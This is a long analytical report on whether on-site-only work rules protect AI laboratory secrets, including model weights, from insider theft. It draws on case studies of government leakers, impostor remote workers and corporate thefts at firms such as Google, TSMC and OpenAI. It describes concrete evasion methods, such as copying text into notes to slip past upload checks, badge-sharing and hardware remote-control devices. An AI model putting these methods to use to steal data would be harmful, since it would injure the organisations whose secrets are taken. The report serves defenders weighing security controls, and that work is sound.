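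These workers seem to be mainly after wages, but some have also taken secrets. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over another scheme, which had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. Prosecutors said that one participant had accessed export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Impostors also tend to go undetected for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, found that North Korean IT worker cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Even if outbound traffic were limited to one megabit per second, an impostor with access to a terabyte of weights could finish copying them about a month before the median time of discovery, unless somebody noticed the traffic.

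The managed devices that would have protected LastPass do little against this scheme, because the laptop is genuine, the company configured it, and it connects from the expected country. The accomplice can even press the button on a hardware login key. An employer might spot remote-control software, but a small device plugged into the laptop's screen and keyboard ports can provide the same control without installing anything.

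Daily attendance would defeat almost every scheme of this kind because the worker is in another country, but so would a single in-person check. If a new employee has to appear once, with original documents, before someone who took part in the interviews, the worker abroad needs a stand-in who looks and sounds like the person on the video call. For a firm that hires remotely, this check costs a flight and a hotel room per recruit. A determined employee could still hand over the laptop afterwards, but the employer can make that riskier by requiring a few unannounced days on site each year. Full-time attendance might also catch the rare employee who has a convincing stand-in, because the stand-in would have to do the job too.

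### Contractors and suppliers

Contractors raise the same problems, but the laboratory has less control over these workers because it does not hire them individually and often does not own their computers or manage the building they work in. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, up from 30% a year earlier.

Most of that figure has little to do with where people work. Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if the attacker used a flaw in a supplier's software, if a supplier was storing the stolen data, or if the attacker broke into a supplier and moved from there into the customer's systems. Only the last resembles a breach through a contractor's remote access. Verizon's example is the theft from the American retailer Target more than a decade ago, in which the attackers entered through a network connection to a vendor.

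In a more recent campaign, attackers stole the digital tokens that Salesloft Drift, a sales program, used to log in to Salesforce, a platform where companies keep customer records. They then copied data belonging to many of Salesloft's customers. The tokens let one program connect to another without an employee logging in, so an on-site-only rule for staff would have had no effect.

When a contractor logs in as an individual user, an on-site rule helps only if it covers them too. A laboratory that recalls its own researchers but lets an outside data-labelling or testing firm keep its remote accounts still gives attackers a way in, and one that may be less secure. Suppliers' security is often poor. In one of Verizon's datasets, only 23% of third-party organisations had completely fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts.

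Bringing every contractor on site would solve this but could rule out many specialist firms. The laboratory can instead lend contractors managed laptops, meet them before granting access, and give them accounts that reach only one system and expire with the contract. Unlike a building badge, these accounts limit the damage even if the contractor's company has already let an attacker in.

### Attacks on offices

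Attackers on another continent can break into a company's systems even if all its employees work on site, for example by sending deceptive emails. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) found that 52% of all the insurer's claims, including fraud as well as break-ins, began with an email attack. Deceptive emails work in much the same way on office and remote workers, although office workers may find it easier to ask a colleague whether a message looks right.

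Offices also have vulnerable network equipment. In July 2026 the US National Security Agency and its allies published *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting*, which advises organisations on securing their routers. Verizon's scans of the internet in 2025 found between 45,000 and 50,000 obsolete wireless modems with management pages open to anyone. Companies had often installed such modems to connect sensors and remote sites, and attackers were using them as relays.

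Organizations whose employees all work on site still use remote-control software. IT departments repair and update office computers with it, and attackers now use the same products, which security systems often treat as safe. Among the system-intrusion breaches Verizon analyzed, the use of legitimate remote-management tools grew by 240% in a year, while the use of purpose-built backdoors fell by 27%. A laboratory could ban working from home and still have such a tool on every computer, where anyone who stole an administrator's login could use it to take control of the machine.

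## Do the major government leaks show that on-site work fails to stop insiders?

Insiders have repeatedly stolen governments' best-protected secrets from guarded buildings without needing remote access, which is the most serious evidence against an on-site-only rule. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb while they lived at a closed laboratory. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira took files out of secure premises between 2010 and 2023. Two more US intelligence employees, Asif Rahman and Nathan Laatsch, have since pleaded guilty after doing the same.

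The major leaks prove that insiders can steal from a secure site. They are much weaker evidence that location makes no difference, because hardly anyone could read the leaked material anywhere else.

### Atomic secrets at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the United States designed its atomic bombs at Los Alamos, a closed laboratory in New Mexico. The army controlled the scientists there more tightly than any AI company could control its staff. The scientists lived behind a fence with their families, soldiers checked passes at the gate, censors read the mail, and residents needed permission to travel beyond the surrounding area.

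Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about three years when he arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. In February 1945 he visited his sister in Massachusetts and gave several pages on the bomb to Harry Gold, a Soviet intelligence courier. In June he drove to Santa Fe and handed Gold a fuller description of the plutonium bomb, and the two met there again in September. Hall, a physicist still in his teens, went to New York on leave in October 1944, found a Soviet contact on his own and gave him a report on the laboratory. He sent more information through couriers in 1945.

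Vetting failed in Fuchs's case. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable, although the British security service had reports of his communist past. Hall had no such record. The fence and passes kept strangers out, but guards were unlikely to catch a physicist who understood the bomb and could write down how it worked once he was outside.

American codebreakers identified both men years later from Soviet wartime cables. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, almost five years after the meeting in Massachusetts. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him. They could not use the decoded cables in court without revealing that the government had read them.

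Isolation slowed Fuchs and Hall down, because Gold had to cross the country to meet Fuchs and Hall had to wait for leave. But a few meetings were enough, since even a few pages were so valuable. The director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, also held a regular colloquium where scientists discussed each other's problems, although the army would have preferred to keep the groups apart. This openness helped to build the bomb, but it also taught Fuchs and Hall about work beyond their own, which gave them more to pass on. An AI laboratory that gathers its best researchers in one secure building would face the same problem, because sharing algorithmic insights would help the research but also give an insider more to leak.

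### Discs, drives and a closed network

Manning, an army intelligence analyst, worked in a SCIF at a base east of Baghdad. Between January and May 2010 Manning copied more than 700,000 files, mostly military reports and diplomatic cables, and sent them to WikiLeaks. Manning carried much of the material out of the room on rewritable CDs. In online chats Manning described bringing in discs that looked like music albums, erasing them and filling them with files. Soldiers there often had discs of music and films, so Manning's attracted no attention, and nobody checked the discs that left the room. The theft ended when Adrian Lamo, a former hacker in whom Manning had confided, reported it to the authorities.

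A simple ban on recordable discs would have stopped this method. The Pentagon tightened its rules on removable media after the arrest, but people whose jobs involved moving data still needed exceptions.

Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems at an underground NSA facility in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass download to 12 July 2012. He copied pages in bulk by giving lists of web addresses to two ordinary tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He then searched colleagues' personal network drives and asked several co-workers for their login credentials. In May 2013, he told his supervisor that he needed time off for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong. According to the Committee, he removed more than 1.5 million documents. The public learned of the theft from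 newspaper stories that June.

*Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (The Intercept, 2016) reported that Snowden and other critics reject the Committee's conclusions. The Committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers, so the Committee's account of his motives deserves some caution. However, Snowden has never denied copying large numbers of files at work and taking them away.

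Motherboard reported that he left with the files on thumb drives, and that the NSA had no reliable list of who could use removable media or who had privileged access to its networks. Without such lists, a guard who found a drive could not easily have known whether its owner was allowed to carry it.

The NSA was slow to tighten its internal controls after the largest theft in its history. Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) audited the agency's measures to limit and monitor privileged users. Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had put two-person access controls on its data centres and machine rooms, but had not fully introduced technology to oversee what privileged users did. Nor had it effectively reduced the number of those users or of the people authorised to transfer data.

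Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA in a guarded building, on an air-gapped network. In April 2016 he copied backups of his unit's files. The CIA found out eleven months later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal CIA task force reported in October 2017 that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the unit had no effective controls on removable media, and that the network lacked the user activity monitoring used on the agency's main systems. Partly for that reason, the task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Prosecutors produced no witness who had seen Schulte carry the data out, but a jury convicted him in 2022.

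This is the government case that most resembles a theft of model weights. Even the lower estimate is far more data than a person could photograph or memorise, and the upper estimate is 34 times the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. The air gap protected the network against outsiders but did very little to stop an employee with a storage device.

### Paper and handwriting

Other insiders took far less and used older methods. Teixeira was an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained classified computers at a base on Cape Cod. He began posting secrets to a chat group on the social media platform Discord as early as February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed out paragraphs, but around January 2023 he switched to photographs of documents, many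 about a war then under way. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, after the images had spread to other sites, and he later received a 15-year sentence.

He was afraid of being caught transcribing documents in the secure work centre, so he began taking them home to photograph them. The presence of colleagues deterred him from copying at his desk but didn't stop the theft, because carrying paper out of the building was easier. On some night shifts, his three-person crew were the only people in the facility, and their main duties were to answer the phones and keep the heating and air conditioning running. Some tasks left one person alone for hours. The unit did not monitor print jobs and had no rules about printed documents. Unit members told inspectors that people often followed each other through doors without using their own badges.

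A secure room with nobody in charge at night and an unmonitored printer is secure mainly against people who don't work there.

Rahman, a CIA analyst, used much the same method. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* describes how, from spring 2024 until November, he printed classified documents and took them home. On 17 October he printed two Top Secret documents about a US ally's plans against an adversary, photographed them and sent them on. The documents appeared on social media the next day with their classification markings visible. The FBI arrested him on 12 November as he arrived at work, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison, according to the department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*.

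In his case, exit controls failed for months, but prosecutors had an indictment three weeks after the documents appeared. A log of everyone who had opened and printed those two documents would have given investigators a short list of suspects. Such logs help only once the agency knows which document has leaked.

Laatsch had to work harder and got much less. He was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the office responsible for catching insiders. In March 2025 the FBI learned that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it secrets. The sender had attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, and investigators identified him as Laatsch from details he had left visible, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.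 An FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as an official of that government.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* reports that Laatsch then copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and took the notes out. He typed them up and on 1 May left them on a thumb drive in a park. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*, reports that the FBI had set up this dead drop, a hidden place for leaving material, to intercept the material. The drive held nine documents. Laatsch copied more in the second half of May, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May when he delivered them. He pleaded guilty in August 2026.

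Cameras at the DIA recorded Laatsch folding pages and stuffing them into his socks. The FBI already knew who he was and had a reason to let him reach the dead drop, so this doesn't prove that the agency's exit checks were useless. It does suggest that a bag search would do little to stop someone from taking a few sheets of paper. But his method severely limited how much he could take. His first three days of copying produced nine documents, while Snowden left with more than 1.5 million.

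### Who noticed, and who reported it

Having colleagues nearby who might notice misconduct is supposed to be one of the main security advantages of on-site work. The Air Force inquiry into Teixeira provides the most detailed evidence on this because it reconstructed who saw what and how they responded.

In July or August 2022 someone saw Teixeira reading intelligence on Top Secret websites, although his job was to maintain the systems. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down. On 15 September a member of the unit saw him copying intelligence onto a post-it note. Supervisors told him to shred it and stop taking notes, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. At a briefing on 25 October he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with information he had no reason to know. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives". On 30 January 2023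 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

After that, more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After discussing them, they gave security officials what the Air Force Inspector General calls a "substantially minimized version", without the written memos. The inquiry found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain had intentionally failed to report what they knew. Some members of the unit had worried that security officials might "overreact". The inquiry concluded that the leak might have ended several months sooner if any of the three had come forward. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

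So the colleagues were observant. They caught him four times in about six months, on a site where nobody monitored the printer. The failure came afterwards, and the inquiry found several ordinary reasons for it besides fear of an overreaction:

- Official guidance was inconsistent about whether to report a problem to a supervisor or to a security officer.
- Formal discipline for staff in Teixeira's position required coordination with a unit in another state, so supervisors had a reason to write an informal memo instead.
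- The unit encouraged its IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, which made his curiosity look less strange.
- Investigators had found some negative information during his background check, but the system did not routinely share such details with a person's unit.

Much of this would apply to a company. Researchers at an AI laboratory often work with friends, their managers may need them for the next training run, and interest in another team's results usually counts in their favour.

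In the other cases, people at work also noticed something unusual. A fellow administrator asked Snowden why his personal network drive was so full. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the House Intelligence Committee describes no further inquiry at that point. Manning overturned a table during a counselling session in December 2009, and a sergeant recorded signs of distress in memos, but Manning kept access to classified systems until the following May. Schulte's managers discovered that he had restored his own administrator rights after they removed them, and they warned him in writing, but he copied the backups within days.

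Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. Many honest employees quarrel with managers or fill their network drives. The published record also omits most cases in which a colleague's report led a manager to remove someone's access early, because such cases rarely reach a court or an official inquiry. Noticing alone did not stop these four people, but we can't infer from their cases how often a report stops someone else.

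The CIA's own suspicions may have led to one recent prosecution. The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, on 23 October 2026, and its director said the arrest followed a referral from the CIA, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he gave secrets to a romantic partner who he knew planned to publish them. They also say he repeatedly opened intelligence reports outside his duties, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The court has not yet tested these claims. If they are true, a person with the right clearance at the CIA could read far more than the job required, as in Teixeira's unit.

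No guard or exit search caught any of these eight insiders. Codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall, an online acquaintance reported Manning, and a tip led the FBI to Laatsch. Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Rahman came to official attention after their material had appeared in public.

### What the record leaves out

Top Secret material is almost always kept on secure premises, so nearly every theft of it has to begin there, however good or bad the protection is. This list of leaks therefore does not show that on-site work fails to protect secrets.

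To compare on-site work with remote access, we would need to know how many people worked under each arrangement and how many of them stole secrets, but there are almost no home workers to count. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who may read secrets only on site, and five of them steal some. If the agency had let everyone work from home, the number might have been five, or 50, or perhaps three because the new system came with better logging. We can't infer from the record which number is right, because the record contains only the five thefts on site.

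More than a million Americans hold Top Secret clearances, and prosecutors bring only a handful of these cases a year. That could mean that the whole system of vetting, secure rooms and severe punishment works well, or that many thefts go undetected.

The best-known cases probably overrepresent people who wanted an audience, such as Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, and underrepresent spies. Publishing a leak reveals the theft, whereas a foreign service keeps quiet about what it has received. The CIA's task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a state that did not publish them, the agency might still not have known about the loss. An AI laboratory worried about a rival state has more to fear from someone like Hall, whom the authorities identified only because they could read Soviet cables.

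Britain could provide a better comparison, since its government lets some staff work on SECRET material at home under the conditions described earlier. But figures comparing losses from home and on-site work do not appear to be public.

A few cases do show what can happen to secrets kept in a private home. John Bolton, the US National Security Advisor in 2018 and 2019, put highly classified information in what he called diary entries. He sent them to two relatives through personal email and a messaging app, and kept copies at his house. After he left office, a hacker who authorities believe is linked to Iran broke into the email account, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*. Bolton reported the break-in but did not tell officials that the account contained secrets.

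Bolton had no authorised remote access, so his case is not evidence of how a well-run home-working system would perform. It does support one argument for keeping material on site. The main danger in a secure room is the people who are allowed in, but keeping the same information in a personal email account also exposes it to hackers anywhere in the world.

### Would remote access have made these thefts easier?

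Since the record is not enough to calculate a rate, the next best approach is to consider what the person in each case could have done from home. Any answer is partly guesswork and assumes that the person would have wanted to steal in either setting. It also depends on whether remote access means a managed laptop that stores files or a display-only session.

Working remotely would have made little difference for Fuchs and Hall, because most of what they gave away was knowledge. Living in an ordinary city would have made it easier to meet a courier, but they might have learned less from colleagues in other groups.

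Manning would have gained little from a laptop at home, because copying files to disc in the SCIF was already easy. A display-only session would have made copying much harder, because the files would never have reached a device with a disc drive.

Snowden's position was similar, except that working remotely on a laptop would have spared him the risk of carrying drives past the guards. A display-only session would have hindered him too, but administrators can often change such restrictions, and he had already persuaded colleagues to lend him their credentials.

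To give Schulte remote access, the CIA would have had to connect its closed network to the outside world, which would also have given foreign hackers a chance to reach it. His theft would have been easier with an ordinary laptop and a fast connection. But a remote system with an egress limit could have protected those files better than the guarded building did. At the illustrative one megabit per second used earlier, the data he took would have needed about 17 days to leave the network by the lower estimate of its size, and more than eight years by the upper estimate.

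Teixeira is the clearest case in favour of an on-site rule. He was afraid of being seen, but at home nobody would have seen him or questioned the post-it note, and he would not have had to carry paper past anyone. Even in a display-only remote session, he could have photographed the screen. Rahman could have done the same without leaving a record of printing. At home, Laatsch could have used a phone to capture in a few minutes what he spent days copying by hand.

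| Case | Main weakness on site | How it came to light | With a laptop at home | With a display-only session at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Hall | Vetting (Fuchs); knowledge carried in memory | Codebreaking, years later | Little different | Little different |
| Manning | Recordable discs that nobody checked | Report by an online contact | Little different | Harder |
| Snowden | Thumb drives, borrowed credentials, weak monitoring of administrators | Newspaper stories | Slightly easier | Probably harder |
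| Schulte | Uncontrolled drives, shared passwords | WikiLeaks | Easier | Harder, with an egress limit |
| Teixeira | Unreported warnings, unmonitored printing | Images spreading online | Easier | Easier |
| Rahman | Printed documents taken home | Images posted online | Easier | Easier |
| Laatsch | Handwritten notes in his socks | Tip about his email | Much easier | Much easier |

By these judgements, ordinary home access would have made none of the thefts harder and several of them easier. So although the best-known leaks all happened on site, they are poor evidence that location is irrelevant.

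The last column groups the cases by how much the thief took. Manning, Snowden and Schulte copied files in bulk, as someone stealing model weights would have to. Their success depended on being able to copy files to a removable drive. Teixeira, Rahman and Laatsch took a few pages at a time, as someone stealing an algorithmic insight probably would, and a private room and a phone would have helped them.

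For the bulk thefts, most of the improvement in the last column would come from the display-only terminals, which an agency could also install in its secure rooms. In 2012, NSA Hawaii was replacing its employees' desktop computers with terminals that displayed a virtual desktop. During the changeover, Snowden asked for a machine that combined the two. He had begun his mass downloads a few weeks earlier.

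## What do thefts at technology companies show about location?

Private companies are more like an AI laboratory than the CIA is, and many of them let the same people access the same secrets from the office and from home. Their insider cases therefore include thefts both in and outside the office, but there are too few to estimate a rate for either. One of the most recent cases allegedly happened inside a frontier laboratory.

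### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

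Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera inside the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended in a different room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. According to the complaint, he had used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

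OpenAI dismissed the charged engineer on the day of his arrest (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder could capture only conversations.

Prosecutors widened their allegations in November, telling the court that Alfozan had recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, many of which might contain trade secrets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Swedish news summary *Åklagare* (Techkoll, 2026). They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret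 theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, as quoted in *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete.

The foreign connection is also unproven. Prosecutors described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan for a Saudi AI programme and asked when he would leave OpenAI. They did not say that this person told him to record or steal anything, according to a CNBC story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案* (2026). On 24 November the magistrate judge, who had earlier jailed Alfozan as a flight risk, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors asked the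 court the next day to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for 3 December. Alfozan, who is presumed innocent, is charged only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan could plant the recorder only because he worked in the building. A remote account would not have let him into an executive's meeting uninvited. But being there also exposed him, because the corridor cameras, the new camera and the abandoned bag all linked him to the devices. The FBI arrested him nine days after OpenAI found the first device.

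A remote employee can record any meeting they are invited to by placing a phone next to the laptop, out of view of office cameras. Recording those meetings is therefore less risky for the thief at home than in the office, but the thief has to be on site to record meetings they are not entitled to attend. The uploads and photographs that prosecutors describe could have happened in either place.

An on-site-only rule does not include the modest controls that would have hindered the alleged bugging. OpenAI could have fitted the conference room with a lock that opened only for people on the guest list, disabled the television's USB port, and searched the room regularly for devices. Hiding executives' calendars from other staff would have made it harder to choose which room to bug.

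### Google's badge readers

Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of documents about the chips and software in the data centres where the company trains its AI models. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal cloud account. Copying the text into notes first helped him avoid Google's checks on files leaving its network.

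Ding spent about five months of that period in China, where he was raising money for a start-up. He uploaded more files in December 2023, when he was in China again. Google noticed and questioned him. He said he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

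Google's investigators also watched security footage from the entrance to Ding's building. According to the indictment, it showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December, so that Ding appeared to be at work in California while he was in China. If an employer checks attendance only by badge scans, an employee can evade an on-site rule with a colleague's help.

Google could have caught the deception without a guard by using software to compare badge records with laptop connection records. Ding's badge was in California in the same week that his laptop was connecting from China. This check requires both kinds of record, which most hybrid employers already keep.

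In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of the espionage charges but upholding the theft convictions (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). He found that the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

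A feeble method went unnoticed for more than a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies, so the judge's description of it should not reassure employers.

An on-site-only rule would have helped slightly. If Google had made those files available only on its premises, Ding would have lost access whenever he was in China. But he could have done the same copying at his desk in California, where a colleague walking past would have seen an engineer typing notes. The main weakness was that his laptop could send files to a personal account. A managed device can block such uploads wherever it is used, and a display-only session with the clipboard turned off would also have stopped the copying into Notes.

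### Photographed screens at TSMC

Ding needed a laptop that could store files, but engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, allegedly needed only phones.

The secrets concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its newest generation of chip manufacturing at the time. Prosecutors in Taiwan said that Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment. From late 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for information about the process so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chen and two TSMC engineers, and asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years.

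Taiwanese newspapers reported that the engineers had opened the documents on company laptops while working remotely and photographed the screens. TSMC has long restricted camera phones at its sites. If the reports are right, the engineers took the photographs where that restriction did not apply, and this is the best corporate evidence that location can matter when other controls are good.

The case resembles the theft of an algorithmic insight, because the settings for an etching step fit in a few photos. A rule that such documents be opened only in a phone-free room would probably have prevented the photos. Chen could still have asked his friends what they remembered, but process settings contain many exact numbers, which are hard to remember.

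TSMC's routine monitoring picked up unusual activity, and the company reported it to the authorities. Monitoring therefore worked on remote sessions, but slowly, since prosecutors traced Chen's requests back more than a year and a half. It was also unlikely to prevent the first photograph, because engineers usually have a legitimate reason to open a process document.

### Photographed screens in an office

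Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, lost customer data in much the same way, except that the screens were in an office.

In May 2025 Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer records. The records covered almost 70,000 people and included names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that the affair would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

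Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company, at a service centre in Indore, India. Former TaskUs employees told reporters that the company had caught a woman there photographing her work computer with her own phone. TaskUs dismissed more than 200 people at the site soon afterwards. Customers suing TaskUs allege that her phone held data on more than 10,000 Coinbase users, and that she took as many as 200 photographs on some days. If that is true, a support agent in a shared office took more photographs in one day than the 160 estimated earlier for a 20,000-line training pipeline.

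The agents worked in the building of their employer, TaskUs, among colleagues and supervisors. But for Coinbase they were remote workers, and Coinbase had to rely on TaskUs to keep phones off the desks.

A properly enforced phone ban would have mattered most. Call centres that handle payment cards often have one. Coinbase could also have hidden each customer's details until that customer called, and raised an alarm when an agent opened far more records than they had calls. Such controls work well in customer support, where each task needs one record, but less well in research, where a scientist may have good reason to read a lot of code in an afternoon.

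Bribery also worked in a crowded office, where working beside colleagues did not deter the woman in Indore for some time. If the allegations about accomplices are correct, some of those colleagues were taking part.

### A colleague who did report it

At Apple, an on-site witness exposed a suspected theft. In January 2019 US prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen, an engineer on the company's secret self-driving car project, with stealing trade secrets. According to the FBI, another employee reported him after seeing him take photographs with a wide-angle lens in the project's restricted workspace. Apple's security staff then found thousands of the project's files on his personal computer, along with about 100 photographs from inside the building. He had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor and was about to travel to China.

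A colleague at Apple reported seeing Chen with a camera, and unlike the warnings about Teixeira, the report reached people who acted on it. But by then most of the material was already on Chen's own computer, and nobody had seen the files being copied.

Copying files looks like ordinary work, and the allegations against Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, involve this kind of copying. xAI sued him in August 2025, saying he had copied confidential material from his company laptop to his own storage shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. At a hearing that September, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried about a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The report says he allegedly took xAI's "entire code base". A thief can use a laptop that can hold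 a code base and connect to personal storage equally well in the office and at home, so the remedy is to change what the laptop can store or connect to.

### Phones, laptops and rooms

| Case | Material | Where the person was | Control most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (alleged) | Talk, and possibly documents | On site for the recorder | Locked meeting rooms and searches for devices |
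| Google | Documents | Partly in California, partly in China | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
| TSMC (alleged) | Documents, as photographs | Off site, according to press reports | A phone-free room |
| Coinbase and TaskUs | Customer records, as photographs | In the supplier's office | A phone ban, and limits on records |
| Apple (alleged) | Files and photographs | On site for the photographs | A camera ban, and blocking copies to personal devices |
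| xAI (alleged) | Code | Either would do | Blocking copies to personal storage |

An order to work in an ordinary office would have obstructed the alleged theft at TSMC, assuming the company enforced its phone rules there, and would have interrupted Ding while he was abroad. It would not have affected the other four cases. A secure room with no phones and a search at the door could also have obstructed the photography in Indore and at Apple, and probably the bugging at OpenAI. For Google and xAI, tighter control of laptops would have been cheaper and more effective than either measure.

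Companies notice some thefts more easily than others, so these few cases may be misleading. Apple had a witness, and OpenAI had a physical object to find. An engineer who photographs a few pages at home once and never goes on to run a rival company leaves almost no evidence. Public cases probably understate that kind of theft, the kind that an on-site-only rule with a phone ban would do most to prevent.

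### Has an insider ever stolen frontier weights?

None of these six cases involves model weights. No public case appears to involve an insider stealing a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it.

Two leaks of AI models probably came from people with authorised access, which makes them insiders in the broad sense. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the company had already sent copies to computers it did not control, so it made no difference where its own staff worked.

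The lack of a known theft of model weights is mildly encouraging. Weights are large, few people can copy them, and code and documents are more useful to an engineer who wants a better job. But the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The company told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. A laboratory whose weights were stolen would have stronger reasons not to disclose it.

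## Do case records and experiments show a difference between on-site and remote workers?

Individual cases show how insiders steal, but comparing how often remote and office workers steal takes a large collection of cases or an experiment that covers both settings, and few of either exist. The best-known collection belongs to CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001. Most of the people in its records who stole company secrets did so on site, but most people worked on site at the time, so the records can't show that offices are riskier.

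### Where the insiders were

CERT's most relevant study, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), is now 15 years old. It examined 50 thefts of trade secrets, source code, business plans and similar material. Engineers and scientists made up 44% of the thieves, and 54% of the cases came from the information technology and telecommunications sector, so the sample is fairly similar to an AI laboratory.

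The insider acted on site in 62% of the cases and by remote access in 22%, and the location was unknown in 24%. These figures add up to 108% because four insiders acted both on site and remotely.

| Where the insider acted | Cases |
|---|---|
| On site only | 27 |
| Remotely only | 7 |
| Both | 4 |
| Unknown | 12 |

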